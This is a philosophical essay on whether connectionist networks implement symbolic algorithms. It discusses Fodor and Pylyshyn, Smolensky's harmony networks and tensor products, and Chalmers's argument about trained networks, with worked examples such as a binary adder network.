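Fodor and Pylyshyn have no objection to networks that implement symbol systems, but they think studying such networks might teach us no more about thought than biochemistry or quantum mechanics does. To check whether a supposed advantage of networks matters to psychology, they suggest asking whether an ordinary computer's hardware has it too. The VAX, a widely used computer of the time, mostly ran programs one step at a time, even though almost all of its circuits were electrically active at once. So parallel activity in the brain does not rule out symbolic thought.

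Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, accept that connectionism is a theory of implementation but deny that this makes it irrelevant. For example, neurons take tens of milliseconds to fire, so a mental process that lasts less than a second may have time for only about a hundred steps in sequence. An algorithm that adds two numbers by repeatedly taking 1 from the second and adding it to the first would need a million rounds to add 1,000,000 and 1,000,000. Most people can do this sum in under a second, so they must be using another algorithm.

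Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the hundred-step limit excludes nothing, because nobody knows whether the firing of neurons is the relevant event. Chater and Oaksford reply that even a limit ten or a hundred times higher would rule out many algorithms, and this seems right. The definition of implementation sets no limit on running time, so it allows algorithms that a brain would be too slow to run. Facts about the brain can then help psychologists choose among them. This narrows down the symbolic algorithms but doesn't show that thought uses none of them.

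Fodor and Pylyshyn say that a Classical system can also resist damage, by spreading each symbol over a large area. Chater and Oaksford reply that in many networks similar things have similar patterns, so damage may turn the pattern for "peach" into the pattern for something related, such as "apricot". This would explain why some errors are close in meaning to the correct word, while spreading out arbitrary symbols would not.

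Their most ambitious example concerns generalisation. If we learn that chimpanzees like onions, we will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. A network with distributed representations can make this generalisation automatically, because the patterns for the two animals overlap and changing the weights for one also changes the network's response to the other. A symbolic system would need rules for this, and Chater and Oaksford doubt that anyone can write enough of them. A rule predicting that Fred will buy his morning paper when he walks past the window, for example, would have to allow for Christmas Day, muggings and indefinitely many other exceptions.

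But if the network's way of storing facts changes its conclusions, the network does not implement the original symbolic algorithm. An algorithm that stores facts only about chimpanzees, and has no rule about similar animals, gives no answer about gorillas. A network that gives the answer that gorillas probably like onions has different input-output behaviour. It might implement some richer symbolic algorithm, but someone would have to describe that algorithm first. So the speed and damage examples show that an implementation can matter to psychology, while the gorilla example is better evidence that some networks do not implement existing symbolic theories. Chater and Oaksford call the gorilla example a toy example and describe connectionist models of this kind as embryonic.

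Chalmers adds that even a complete symbolic theory of structured thought would cover only part of the mind. Perception, movement and memory seem to depend much less on such structure. He imagines two behaviourists telling the first cognitive psychologists that, since everyone accepts conditioning, cognitive theories must either ignore it or merely implement behaviourism. Conditioning is real, but a theory of the mind has to explain many other things too.

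### A network that adds in columns

Some networks do implement symbolic algorithms in the strict sense. We can show this with a network that adds binary numbers in columns, using two units for each column. Write a and b for the column's two digits and c for the carry that comes in from the right. Each unit outputs 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise:

- **Carry unit:** a + b + c is at least 2.
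- **Sum unit:** a + b + c − 2 × carry is at least 1.

Both conditions compare a weighted sum with a threshold, so ordinary units can compute them. The sum unit's input from the carry unit has a weight of −2, and its other inputs each have a weight of 1. If a column contains three 1s, for example, the carry unit outputs 1 and the sum unit receives 3 − 2 = 1, so it outputs 1 too. Together the outputs are 11, which is three in binary.

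To add two-digit numbers, we need two pairs of units, with the carry unit of the ones column feeding into both units of the twos column. The last carry becomes the first digit of the answer. The table shows the network adding 3 and 1, which are 11 and 01 in binary, with one unit computing its output at each step:

| Step | Unit | Calculation | Output | State of column addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
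| Start | none | none | none | No digits written, carry 0 |
| 1 | Ones carry | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 1 | No change |
| 2 | Ones sum | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 | Ones digit 0, carry 1 |
| 3 | Twos carry | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | 1 | No change |
| 4 | Twos sum | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 | Twos digit 0, carry 1 |

The answer is 100 in binary, or 4. The last column of the table gives the abstraction map. Column addition writes a digit and passes on a carry in one step, but the network takes two. The column is still unfinished after the carry unit produces its output, so the map keeps the old carry until the sum unit finishes.

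The map meets all four conditions for implementation. The network's initial state corresponds to the start of column addition, and each of its steps either completes a column or changes nothing at the coarse level. The network always finishes and gives the right answer for all sixteen pairs of two-digit binary numbers. Column addition is a symbolic algorithm, so the network implements a symbolic algorithm.

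### Larger constructions

Symbolic algorithms can be implemented by networks with distributed representations as well as by localist networks like the adder, where each unit stands for a digit or a carry. In 1985, David Touretzky and Geoffrey Hinton built a network that ran a production system, a kind of program that applies if-then rules to a memory of facts. The network stored the facts as distributed representations. Touretzky (1987), in *Issues in Symbol Processing*, classes this work as "implementational connectionism", which studies how networks might carry out ordinary symbol processing. Chater and Oaksford cite the same network when they warn that many features of standard symbolic systems are hard to build this way.

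Later researchers automated the work for transformers, the type of network behind most of today's language models. In 2021 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations match what the parts of a transformer can do. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a transformer. They used it for tasks such as sorting and counting how often each item occurs in a list. The resulting transformers carry out human-written programs without being trained.

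Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, give a more general method. They start from a circuit, a fixed arrangement of gates that each perform one elementary operation, such as a logical AND or a multiplication. They replace each gate with a small network whose units output 0 whenever their weighted sum is negative. On a digital computer, the resulting network computes exactly what the circuit does, even when a number becomes too large and wraps round. It has roughly the same shape as the circuit, and its number of units grows with the number of gates. The method covers, for example, shortest-path algorithms and Turing machines that run for a limited time.

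Older theorems showed that networks can approximate almost any function, but not that they can reproduce the steps that compute it. Kratsios and colleagues show that networks can also reproduce these steps, as the strict sense of implementation requires. Together with the adder, this result shows that neural networks as such can implement symbolic algorithms, including large and complicated ones.

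It does not follow that trained networks do so. Kratsios and colleagues study what a network could compute with unlimited perfect data and ideal training, and they choose the circuit before they build the network. Touretzky describes how connectionists used this difference between designing and training to answer the comparison with transistors. Engineers design a computer's circuits to carry out a set of instructions, so those instructions fully describe what it computes. A learning procedure only reduces a network's errors, and the resulting network need not have a symbolic description.

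Touretzky was not convinced, because he thought the networks of the 1980s did without symbols only because their tasks were too easy. For example, a single unit can learn when a thermostat should turn on the heating. He thought richer tasks might force a network to process symbols, such as understanding that if John goes into a restaurant where Mary works, Mary will bring the menu and John will read it. Today's language models can do this, but their success doesn't show whether they use symbols to do it.

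### The program that runs the network

Most neural networks run as programs on digital computers, so implementation also goes in the other direction. To compute the carry in the ones column of the adder, a program might fetch the three inputs, add two of them, add the third, compare the total with 2 and store the result. Only the last step changes the network's state. An abstraction map can use the activations stored in the computer's memory and ignore the unfinished calculations. The program therefore implements the network, as long as we describe the network with the same rounded numbers the computer uses.

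This does not show that every such network is symbolic. The program operates on symbols, but they stand for weights and activations, and the program has smaller steps than the network. For the network to implement a symbolic algorithm about its subject matter, such as sums or sentences, the network would need to have smaller steps than that algorithm. We know this is true of the adder because we have a second map, from the network to column addition. Since implementation is transitive, the program then implements column addition too. Without that second map, we know only that the program implements the network.

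Fodor and Pylyshyn accept the same point about parallel algorithms. They note that when a VAX simulates a parallel machine, the relevant algorithm is parallel, even if the VAX carries it out one step at a time. Aydede similarly observes that a computer's basic architecture often isn't Classical in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, although the computer can implement Classical systems.

When a computer runs GPT-J, one of the language models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied, the computer's circuits constantly add numbers and carry digits. But those numbers come from the model's weights and activations. If someone asks the model for 36 + 59, the carries in the circuits do not show that the model itself uses the school method of addition.

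## Smolensky's case for approximation instead of implementation

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that connectionist models either fail to explain thought or merely implement a symbol system. In the same year, Smolensky proposed a third possibility, in which a network's units follow exact numerical laws but symbolic rules describe the network only approximately. The network would sometimes violate these rules, so they would not be a coarser version of its algorithm.

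### Units, concepts and rules

Smolensky places a network's units at a subconceptual level, between the more familiar neural and conceptual levels. The neural level describes neurons, and the conceptual level describes thinking in terms of concepts that people consciously use, such as the words "go" and "went". In Rumelhart and McClelland's network for forming the English past tense, for example, units stand for features of sound such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", and the word "go" is a large pattern over these features.

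Smolensky argues that how well symbolic rules describe a network depends on what the network is doing. A pupil who has just learned column addition recalls one rule at a time and carries it out. A network could do the same by storing the rules as patterns of activity, and a symbolic program would then describe it to a good approximation. But Smolensky's central hypothesis is that intuition, in which he includes perception, fluent speech and expert judgement, has no conceptual-level description that is at once complete, formal and precise. Only the equations for the units meet all three conditions. Cognitive scientists had usually assumed instead that experts follow rules unconsciously.

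Smolensky presents this as a hypothesis and does not try to show that it is true. He says it would be refuted if the correct models of intuition turned out to be symbolic programs translated into networks, with exact rules at the conceptual level. In that case, connectionism would be mere implementation.

In commentaries published with the paper, several writers question whether the levels differ as Smolensky claims. William Lycan asks why a unit that represents a feature of sound is not itself a symbol, since symbolic theories never required people to have words for all their symbols. R. J. Nelson points out that ordinary computers also have a fine-grained, parallel level. A circuit carries out a program's ADD instruction using its own algorithm, yet it does exactly what the instruction requires, so small parallel steps alone do not make the higher-level rules approximate.

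Eric Dietrich and Chris Fields object that Smolensky turns a practical difficulty into a principle. He says exact conceptual descriptions are generally not tractable. They reply that if we know the network's equations and which patterns stand for which concepts, we can calculate which concepts come next as precisely as we like. They are right, but the calculation would have to use the states of the individual units. Suppose two states of the network both correspond to "the current has gone down", but one leads to the right conclusion about a voltage and the other to a wrong one. Then no rule stated only in terms of the current can predict which conclusion will follow, and a conceptual-level algorithm would need rules that predict this in order to match the network exactly.

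### The comparison with physics

Smolensky compares the relation between symbolic and subsymbolic models to that between Newtonian and quantum mechanics. Rumelhart and McClelland had already used this comparison in 1985. The psychologist Donald Broadbent had objected that their distributed model of memory was about implementation and so did not compete with psychological theories. They replied that conventional theories might instead approximate models like theirs, as Newtonian mechanics approximates quantum mechanics.

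In quantum mechanics, a moving object has a wavelength equal to Planck's constant divided by the product of its mass and speed. For a 150-gram ball moving at 40 metres per second, this is about 10⁻³⁴ metres, which is far too small to matter. For an electron moving at a million metres per second, it is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, which is larger than a typical atom. Newton's laws therefore work for balls but fail for electrons in atoms.

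The comparison shows how a lower-level theory can explain a higher-level one without implementing it. Quantum mechanics explains when Newton's laws will be nearly right, but it does not carry out those laws in smaller steps. Smolensky wants a theory of networks to explain in the same way when symbolic rules will be nearly right. By contrast, when a compiler translates a program into machine instructions, the original program remains an exact description of what the machine does.

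The comparison can also mislead. The errors of Newtonian mechanics for a thrown ball are too small to measure, whereas Smolensky expects symbolic rules to describe intuition only roughly. Physicists can also say which quantities have to be large or small for the approximation to hold, but Smolensky has no such list for thought in general.

Carol Cleland argues that the exact theory doesn't always give the better explanation, using an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. A cubical peg 15/16 of an inch wide passes through a square hole one inch wide, but not through a round hole one inch in diameter. The peg is over 1.3 inches across the diagonal, and that fact explains the result better than the laws governing its particles would. So even if exact laws hold only for units, the best explanations in psychology may still be about concepts.

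Stich, in *From connectionism to eliminativism*, draws a more radical conclusion from the same comparison. He argues that if networks like Smolensky's succeeded, symbolic theories would be false, just as Newtonian mechanics is false if quantum mechanics is right. He adds that mental symbols might not exist, and compares them to caloric, the fluid that scientists once believed caused heat. Caloric theory made increasingly accurate predictions for years, but there is no caloric. A false theory can also be about things that do exist, as early theories of the planets were. Stich thinks that mental symbols are more like caloric, but admits that this is a judgement call. Smolensky expected research on networks to enrich symbolic theories, not to replace them.

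It is also unclear what "approximately true" means for a theory of mental steps. Louise Antony and Joseph Levine suggest that a symbolic theory might describe an ideal system whose hardware sometimes fails, or one part of a more complicated system. If it does neither, they argue, the theory can be right only about inputs and outputs, and its account of the steps between them is fantasy.

### A network that solves circuit problems

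Smolensky's most detailed example is a network that he and Mary Riley described in 1984. It answers questions about one simple electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a certain resistance increases. The answers specify only whether each quantity goes up, goes down or stays the same. Feature units record these changes. Each of the other units, called knowledge atoms, corresponds to a combination of changes that the laws of physics allow.

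Ohm's law, for example, says that voltage equals current times resistance. If each of the three quantities can go up, go down or stay the same, there are 27 combinations, and the law allows 13 of them. When current and resistance both go up, voltage has to go up. When current goes up and resistance goes down, voltage can go up, go down or stay the same. The network encodes Ohm's law across the knowledge atoms for the allowed combinations, and no single unit contains it.

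Each connection in the network is a soft constraint, meaning a preference that other connections can outweigh. A harmony function measures how well a state of the whole network satisfies these preferences. To ask a question, we fix the feature units for the changes we know about. The other units then change at random, with a bias towards states of higher harmony. The temperature, which controls how random these changes are, falls towards zero as the network runs. If we fix "resistance up" and "voltage the same", the only one of the 13 combinations that fits has the current going down.

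A small calculation shows how preferences can come to look like rules. Suppose only two states are available, a right answer with harmony 3 and a wrong one with harmony 2. In networks of this kind, once they have settled at a temperature T, the probability of each state is proportional to e^(harmony/T):

| Temperature | Odds in favour of the right answer | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
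| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.2 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 to 1 | 99.995% |

The difference in harmony is the same in every row, but at low temperatures the network almost never goes against it.

According to Smolensky, the network always answers a well-posed question correctly if it has unlimited time. Its units change their values hundreds of times before it reaches an answer. At certain points, part of the network settles on part of the answer, for instance that the current has gone down. This happens in essentially the same order as the steps of a symbolic program that applies the laws one at a time, so it looks as if the laws were written inside the network.

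The network's behavior under other conditions shows that it doesn't implement a symbolic algorithm. With less time, it is more likely to stop at a wrong answer. When a question gives too little information, the network settles on one of the possible answers, whereas a program that draws only conclusions that must be true would not choose between them. The information can also be contradictory, for instance if we fix "resistance up", "current up" and "voltage the same". The standard rules of logic allow us to derive anything from a contradiction. The network instead satisfies as many of its constraints as it can, and violates Ohm's law only when it has to.

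The network and the rule-based program give different outputs for incomplete and contradictory questions, so they don't meet Chalmers's requirement that the two algorithms have the same input-output behaviour. They can even differ on well-posed questions, because the network is guaranteed to give the right answer only if it has unlimited time, and every real run has to stop.

It is less clear whether the network is a finer-grained version of the program. Its steps are smaller, but an abstraction map has to match each of them to a permitted step of the program or to no change, and "essentially the same order" is not enough to show that it can. Since the units change at random, the network may also retract part of an answer, which a program that only adds conclusions never does. Still, the similar order suggests that the program describes more than the network's outputs, so Antony and Levine's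 word "fantasy" seems too strong. Some of the order may come from the problem itself, because one sometimes has to know the current before working out a voltage.

The circuit model is limited evidence for Smolensky's general view, partly because its designers built in its knowledge by hand. Dan Lloyd notes that its units are assigned to features of the task, so the model shows how soft constraints can imitate rules but shows less about distributed representations. Robert Lindsay adds that symbolic models can have soft constraints too, and Smolensky grants that extra machinery can soften a symbolic program. So the network might still implement a program with soft rules, even though it does not implement one with strict rules.

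### Structure without separate parts

Smolensky also had to explain how a network without separate symbols could represent structured thoughts. In his 1988 paper, he describes a pattern for a cup with coffee, made of features such as "hot liquid" and "upright container with a handle". Subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee leaves "hot liquid" and "burnt odor", among other features, but also "brown liquid contacting porcelain", so the remainder represents coffee in the context of a cup. Starting from a can with coffee would leave a different remainder, so the network has many similar patterns for coffee, none of which is the symbol for coffee.

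Tensor products, which Smolensky developed in the late 1980s, offer a more exact method. The thought "John loves the girl" has two roles, the lover and the loved, and two fillers, John and the girl. Suppose we give each of them a pattern of two numbers:

- John = (1, 2) and the girl = (3, 1)
- lover = (1, 1) and loved = (1, −1)

To bind a filler to a role, we multiply each number in the filler by each number in the role. Mathematicians call the resulting grid an outer product. We then add the two grids:

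| | John as lover | The girl as loved | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1, 1 | 3, −3 | 4, −2 |
| Bottom row | 2, 2 | 1, −1 | 3, 1 |

Four units with the activations 4, −2, 3 and 1 represent the whole thought. We recover the lover by multiplying each row of the sum, entry by entry, by the pattern for the lover role, adding the products and halving the result. The top row gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and the bottom row gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so the answer is (1, 2), the pattern for John. The girl's pattern doesn't affect the result, because multiplying the two role patterns together and adding gives 1 − 1 = 0.

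For "the girl loves John", the same method gives 4, 2, 3 and −1. A network can turn either thought into the other by reversing the signs of its second and fourth units. This works for any two fillers, so the operation is sensitive to the structure of the thought, but it works without isolating John or the girl. A symbolic program might swap them in three steps. It would copy the first name to a spare location, move the second name into the first name's place, and put the copy where the second name had been. The network makes only two changes, so it cannot implement this procedure. It does implement a "procedure" that swaps the names in a single step, but so does anything else that gives the right answers.

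This example is unusually tidy because reversing a sign is a linear operation. Smolensky notes that in purely linear networks, laws of the same kind hold exactly at both levels. But most interesting networks are not linear. Suppose no unit can have an activation above 3. The pattern for "John loves the girl" becomes 3, −2, 3 and 1, and the lover we recover is (0.5, 2), which is close to John's pattern but not the same. If John loves Michael instead, and Michael's pattern is (0, 1), the activations are 1, 1, 3 and 1, all within the limit, so we recover John's pattern exactly. What we recover for John depends on whom he loves, much as the pattern for coffee depends on its container.

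Fodor and McLaughlin argued in 1990 that parts which don't occur cannot cause anything, and they aimed this argument at tensor products in particular. The network has units with the activations 4, −2, 3 and 1, but no units with the activations 1, 1, 2 and 2 that represent John as lover. What happens next depends only on the first four activations, which are sums. Binding (4, 3) and (−2, 1) to the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1) would produce the same sums.

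Smolensky's reply, developed over the following years, was that parts can explain what a network does without being causes. The activations cause everything the network does, but to explain why the same two sign changes work for every pair of fillers, we have to mention fillers, roles and how they combine. Similarly, we can explain a boat's path by adding the river's velocity to the boat's velocity through the water, although the boat has only one velocity over the ground.

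This reply seems right about explanation, but neither side's argument settles whether such a network implements a symbolic algorithm. An abstraction map can use the whole state of the network, so it can recover John from all four units even if no part of the network is John. Whether the network implements the algorithm then depends on whether its steps match the algorithm's.

### Faulty implementation or none

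Someone who wants to keep the symbolic account could treat every departure from the rules as noise, and the circuit network as a faulty implementation of a rule-based program. A pocket calculator seems to offer a precedent. If we enter 99,999,999 + 1 on an eight-digit calculator, it shows an error because the answer has nine digits. The calculator may still implement addition exactly for sums of up to eight digits, though not for all whole numbers. We can also describe the failure in terms of digits, since the calculator has no ninth digit to hold the last carry. If we add a rule for that carry, the symbolic description is exact again.

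This doesn't work for the circuit network. We cannot make the strict rules exact by excluding difficult questions, because a run of limited length can give a wrong answer even to an easy one. A simple extra rule won't predict the answers to contradictory questions either, because those answers depend on the combined strengths of many constraints.

A harder case is a calculator with a loose contact that sometimes shows 8 instead of 9. No rule about digits predicts when it will do this. We would still call it a faulty adder, because its makers designed it to add and their design determines what counts as a fault. No one designed the steps a trained network takes, so although we can call a wrong output a fault, we can't call a step a fault just because it is unexpected.

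The errors also have different causes. A loose contact is separate from the circuits that do the adding, so repairing it can remove the errors without affecting the addition. In the circuit network, the same soft constraints produce both the right answers and the departures from the strict rules, so no repair would remove the departures and leave strict rules behind. It therefore seems more accurate to say that the network does not implement the strict rules than to call it a faulty implementation of them.

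### Degrees and tolerances

This conclusion puts the circuit network in the same class as a network unrelated to circuits, although the circuit network is clearly closer to the rule-based program. We could capture this difference by saying that one algorithm approximately implements another if some abstraction map meets the conditions for implementation within a stated tolerance. Unlike exact implementation, approximate implementation would come in degrees.

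There is more than one way to measure closeness, however. One adding machine might get 99 sums in 100 right and give a wildly wrong answer for the other, while a second always gives an answer that is too high by 1. The first is right more often, but the second has the smaller worst error. Closeness in outputs can also differ from closeness in steps. A lookup table can get every sum right without any carries. Conversely, if each step of a procedure matches with a probability of 99%, independently, all twenty steps of a twenty-step procedure will match only about 82% of the time.

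Approximate implementation is not transitive. If F and G give different outputs for 5% of inputs, and G and H also differ for 5%, then F and H may differ for as many as 10%. In a long enough chain, the first and last algorithms may give different outputs for every input, even though each algorithm is close to the next.

Dietrich and Fields say that our explanatory goals determine how much precision we need. This seems right, but it means that whether a network approximately implements an algorithm depends partly on why we are asking. A psychologist might accept a model that makes errors about as often as people do, while an engineer might accept only one error in a million. Both standards are reasonable if they are chosen before the comparison, but someone who chooses the tolerance afterwards can make almost any network pass or fail. Researchers who test trained networks now use numerical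 measures of approximate match, but they still have to decide how high a score is good enough.

They also have to decide which inputs to compare. Smolensky describes a network with 40 features of rooms, such as whether a room has a window or a toilet. When someone specifies a ceiling and an oven, the network infers that the room has a coffee cup but no fireplace. It behaves as though it had a stored description of a kitchen, although no unit stands for kitchens. In *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, McCarthy (1987) points out that all the network's inputs are properties of a single room. It cannot learn that a butler's pantry is the room between the kitchen and the dining room, and researchers might have to build an entirely new network for that. If the description of rooms were symbolic, they could add a statement about which rooms are next to each other. A network and a symbolic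 theory can therefore agree on every input the network accepts and still differ greatly in what researchers can add to them.

In the published version of his commentary, McCarthy gives the example of someone reading English aloud, who can learn in a moment that Q in Chinese names stands for the sound "ch". This person can't be adjusting thousands of connections that quickly. Smolensky's proposal that networks store verbal rules as patterns of activity would explain this, but most networks of the time could not do it. Today's language models can follow such an instruction without changing their weights, so the example no longer shows a limit of networks in general.

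### Why a network would agree with rules at all

Even approximate agreement between a network and a symbolic program needs an explanation. Programmers design a symbolic program so that its steps respect what its symbols mean. For example, it goes from "resistance up" and "voltage the same" to "current down". In a network, many numerical interactions between units that have no such meanings change the patterns. One objection to Smolensky is that it would be close to a miracle if the patterns followed the program even roughly, unless someone had built the network to implement the program, in which case it would be an implementation after all. Antony and Levine present a similar dilemma. Either a network's connections and learning ensure that it respects the structure of thoughts, in which case it implements symbolic processes, or any such structure in it is an accident.

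The circuit model gives this objection some support, because its designers chose knowledge atoms that fit the laws of circuits. But they built in preferences for certain combinations of changes, not the steps of a program that derives one change from another. So a network can be designed to agree with rules without implementing them.

Training can have a similar effect. If the training examples use the answers that certain rules give, a network that learns the task will agree with those rules on most of its outputs, even if it doesn't contain them. But training on answers doesn't explain why the network's intermediate steps would match the steps of the rules. If they did match, although nobody had trained the network to produce them, that would be much better evidence than its right answers that it implements the rules.

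## Chalmers's argument that trained networks do not implement symbolic algorithms

Smolensky offered his view as a hypothesis, and the designers of his circuit network built in its knowledge by hand. By 2023, large trained networks could translate, write programs and hold conversations, and Chalmers used their success as evidence that they do not implement symbolic algorithms. He made the argument in a commentary on Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum's *The best game in town* (2023), which defends a language of thought with experiments from across cognitive science. Chalmers distinguished two language of thought hypotheses and argued that these experiments support only the weaker one.

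### Two versions of the language of thought

The representational version says that thought involves sentence-like mental representations. Chalmers traces it to the medieval philosopher William of Ockham and finds it hard to deny. To judge that Biden is president, people combine a representation of Biden with a representation of being president, and they can reuse the representation of Biden to judge that he is from Delaware. Sentence-like representations may also include counterparts of words such as "and", "all" and "always".

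The computational version adds that thinking is computation over these representations. Chalmers credits it to Fodor's *The Language of Thought* (1975). In its classical form, all cognitive computation works this way, and the smallest items that represent anything are also the smallest that computation operates on. A program that stores the list (PRESIDENT BIDEN) and answers questions by matching and copying the two atoms fits both versions.

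A network can fit the representational version alone. Smolensky's tensor products, for example, combine the same patterns into different thoughts, but the network computes on individual units, which do not stand for John or the girl. Chalmers thinks large language models arguably also combine structured representations with subsymbolic computation.

Evidence that a system has structured representations does not settle how it computes. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum describe a language of thought by six properties, and Chalmers checks whether any of them is a claim about computation. Four concern only the representations, which separate predicates from arguments ("is president" from "Biden"), keep roles independent of what fills them, include logical operators and have abstract content. The fifth, inferential promiscuity, means roughly that many kinds of inference can use the same representation,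 and Chalmers says that a subsymbolic system could have it. The sixth is that the parts of a representation stay separate when they combine. Tensor products lack this property, but many language models, which use a separate pattern for each word, have it. Chalmers concludes that defending the computational version of the language-of-thought hypothesis would require a seventh property that ties the smallest representations to the smallest computational steps, and he thinks strong evidence for that is much harder to find.

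### The argument in four steps

Chalmers's argument about implementation takes up only a few sentences of the commentary. We can set it out like this:

1. A network implements a symbolic algorithm only if the network is a finer-grained version of the algorithm and has the same input-output behaviour.
2. So if a network implemented a symbolic algorithm, that algorithm would reproduce the network's behaviour, including how it learns and generalises.
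3. The success of deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, is strong evidence that no symbolic algorithm reproduces the behaviour of the most interesting networks.
4. The most interesting networks are therefore never implementations of symbolic algorithms.

Chalmers also suggests why symbolic algorithms would fall short. A network may be able to combine representations and take them apart, much as a symbolic program does, but these are a tiny subset of the operations it could perform on distributed representations. It can also transform a whole pattern without going through its parts. Chalmers thinks such holistic operations probably account for most of what networks can do.

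### Whether learning is part of the behaviour

A trained network and the procedure that trained it are different algorithms. The trained network takes a question and gives an answer. The training procedure takes a set of examples and random starting weights, and produces a trained network. Chalmers draws evidence from both, though he relies more on learning and generalising than on what networks do after training.

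A claim about what a trained network implements should not depend on how the network learned. The binary adder with hand-chosen weights implements column addition. If someone trained a second network and it ended up with exactly the same weights, the two would go through the same states for every sum, so both would implement column addition. If learning were part of their behaviour, they would behave differently, although no test on the finished networks could tell them apart. In the 1990s, Chalmers took a similar view of his own network for passive sentences, writing that he had used learning simply as a means to an end and that the important result was the existence of the final network.

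Generalisation, by contrast, means giving good outputs for inputs that were not in the training set. These outputs are part of the trained network's behaviour, so any algorithm that the network implements has to reproduce them. Some learning also takes place after training. If we give a language model three examples of an invented rule and then a new case, it may apply the rule without any change to its weights. The examples are part of the input, so an algorithm that matches the model would have to learn from them too.

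When a claim is about the whole learner, the behaviour includes learning in the usual sense, and the input is a series of examples followed by a question. Suppose a program adopts a rule for carrying after one example with a carry, while a network adjusts its weights slightly after every example. After 100 examples, the program might get every sum right and the network only half. After 10,000, both might get every sum right. The two learners have different input-output behaviour, so neither implements the other, but the adders they end up with may both implement column addition.

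Chalmers therefore has good reason to include learning in his argument against the view that the mind implements a symbol system, since people learn all their lives. Learning supports the argument much less when it is applied to a language model whose weights no longer change. For such a model, the argument has to rest on its outputs after training, including its outputs for new inputs.

### What the failure of symbolic programs shows

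Chalmers's claim that symbolic algorithms cannot duplicate the behaviour of these networks is too strong if taken literally. Suppose a model knows 50,000 words and reads prompts of exactly ten words. A table with about 10⁴⁷ rows could list its output for every prompt. Nobody could build the table, but it is a symbolic way to get the same outputs, and so is the program that runs the network. We therefore have to limit the claim to algorithms that have intermediate states and whose symbols stand for the network's subject matter, such as words or digits.

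With those limits, the evidence is that programmers spent decades writing symbolic programs for tasks like translation, and trained networks now do these tasks far better. But the programs and networks differ in how they were made as well as in their use of symbols. People wrote the programs, which therefore contained only rules that people could think of and had time to write down, while training sets a network's billions of weights automatically. Chater and Oaksford's doubt that anyone could write enough rules for everyday reasoning concerns a limit on programmers, which may not be a limit on symbolic algorithms.

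A network might also have learned a symbolic algorithm with a hundred million rules that would do far better than handwritten programs. So we should expect deep learning to succeed whether networks work without symbols or implement symbolic algorithms too large for anyone to write. Its success is strong evidence only against the view that networks implement the symbolic theories cognitive scientists had already proposed.

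Chalmers could reply that an algorithm with a hundred million rules would be of little use to the symbolic side. Fodor and Pylyshyn hoped that psychologists could understand thought through its symbolic description and ignore the network underneath. If the symbolic description is as complicated as the network, that hope fails. This suggests weakening the third step to claim only that no symbolic algorithm much simpler than the network reproduces its behaviour. The record of handwritten programs supports this version better than the original, although researchers might still find such an algorithm.

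Ruling out one symbolic algorithm is much easier than ruling out all of them. Implementation requires exactly the same outputs, so a single mismatch shows that a network does not implement a given algorithm. Showing that it implements no symbolic algorithm requires an argument that also covers algorithms nobody has described.

The word "never" makes the claim stronger still, because it also covers networks that nobody has trained yet. Some networks, such as the binary adder, implement symbolic algorithms, so the claim depends on which networks are "the most interesting". If these are the most capable ones, a single such network that implements a symbolic algorithm would refute the claim. If a network no longer counts as interesting once someone finds such an algorithm in it, the claim is irrefutable but empty. Since Chalmers appeals to evidence, he presumably means something like capable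 networks. His evidence would justify saying that these networks probably haven't implemented symbolic algorithms so far, but not that they never will.

### The network for passive sentences

The appeal to holistic operations rests on Chalmers's experiment with a network that turned compressed active sentences into passive ones without unpacking them. Chalmers outlined the experiment in *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong* (1990) and described it at greater length in *Syntactic Transformations on Distributed Representations*.

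The 125 active sentences combined five subjects, five verbs and five objects, and each sentence had a passive version. Each word had its own code over 13 units. To compress the sentences, Chalmers trained a separate network with 39 input units, 13 hidden units and 39 output units. It received three words side by side and learned to reproduce them at its output. Because all the information about the words had to pass through the 13 hidden units, their activations came to represent all three words together.

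A passive sentence has more than three words, so the network compressed it in stages. For "Michael is loved by John", it compressed "is loved" and "by John" separately, with an empty item in the third place of each. It then compressed "Michael" and the two results into 13 numbers.

The second network, which made the sentences passive, had 13 input units, 13 hidden units and 13 output units. After training on 75 randomly chosen pairs, it got the other 50 right.

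The experiment is large enough to show that a network can use a sentence's structure without extracting the words, but it is weaker evidence about how well networks generalise. Each name was the subject of 25 of the 125 active sentences, and on average 15 of those 25 were in the training set. So the second network had almost certainly seen every name and every verb in every position, and it only had to handle new combinations. A person can also make a sentence passive when it contains a name they have just heard for the first time.

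The compressing network had trained on all 250 sentences, including the ones in the test. When it trained on only a random sample, it had a limited ability to encode and decode the rest. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* attributes this mainly to how Chalmers coded the words, not to the type of network, and reports that perfect generalisation is possible on his original material.

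The experiment also doesn't show that symbolic algorithms cannot reproduce a network's behaviour. A single rule that swaps the two names and puts the verb in the passive gets all 125 sentences right. If the network fails to implement a symbolic algorithm, it must be because its steps don't match the algorithm's. The outputs of large language models, by contrast, are hard to reproduce symbolically, but outputs alone don't show whether the steps that produce them are holistic, as Chalmers's argument requires.

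Whether the second network's steps match those of a symbolic program depends on how we count them. If computing a layer is one step, the network takes two steps, from input to hidden layer and from hidden layer to output. That is too few to implement a program that takes out three words one at a time and then writes them in a new order. If computing a unit is one step, the network takes 26, and an abstraction map could cheat by reading the words from the input pattern and using the number of finished units to decide how far the program has got. We would learn nothing from this about how the network works, but Chalmers's definition doesn't exclude it.

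A holistic operation can also be a single step in a symbolic algorithm. For example, a larger system could find out whom John loves by making "John loves Michael" passive and then reading off the first name. At a coarse grain, it goes from an active sentence to a passive sentence to a name. The system could implement this two-step algorithm even if it makes the sentence passive holistically. So a network that uses holistic operations may still implement a symbolic algorithm, provided that its states between those operations correspond to the algorithm's states.

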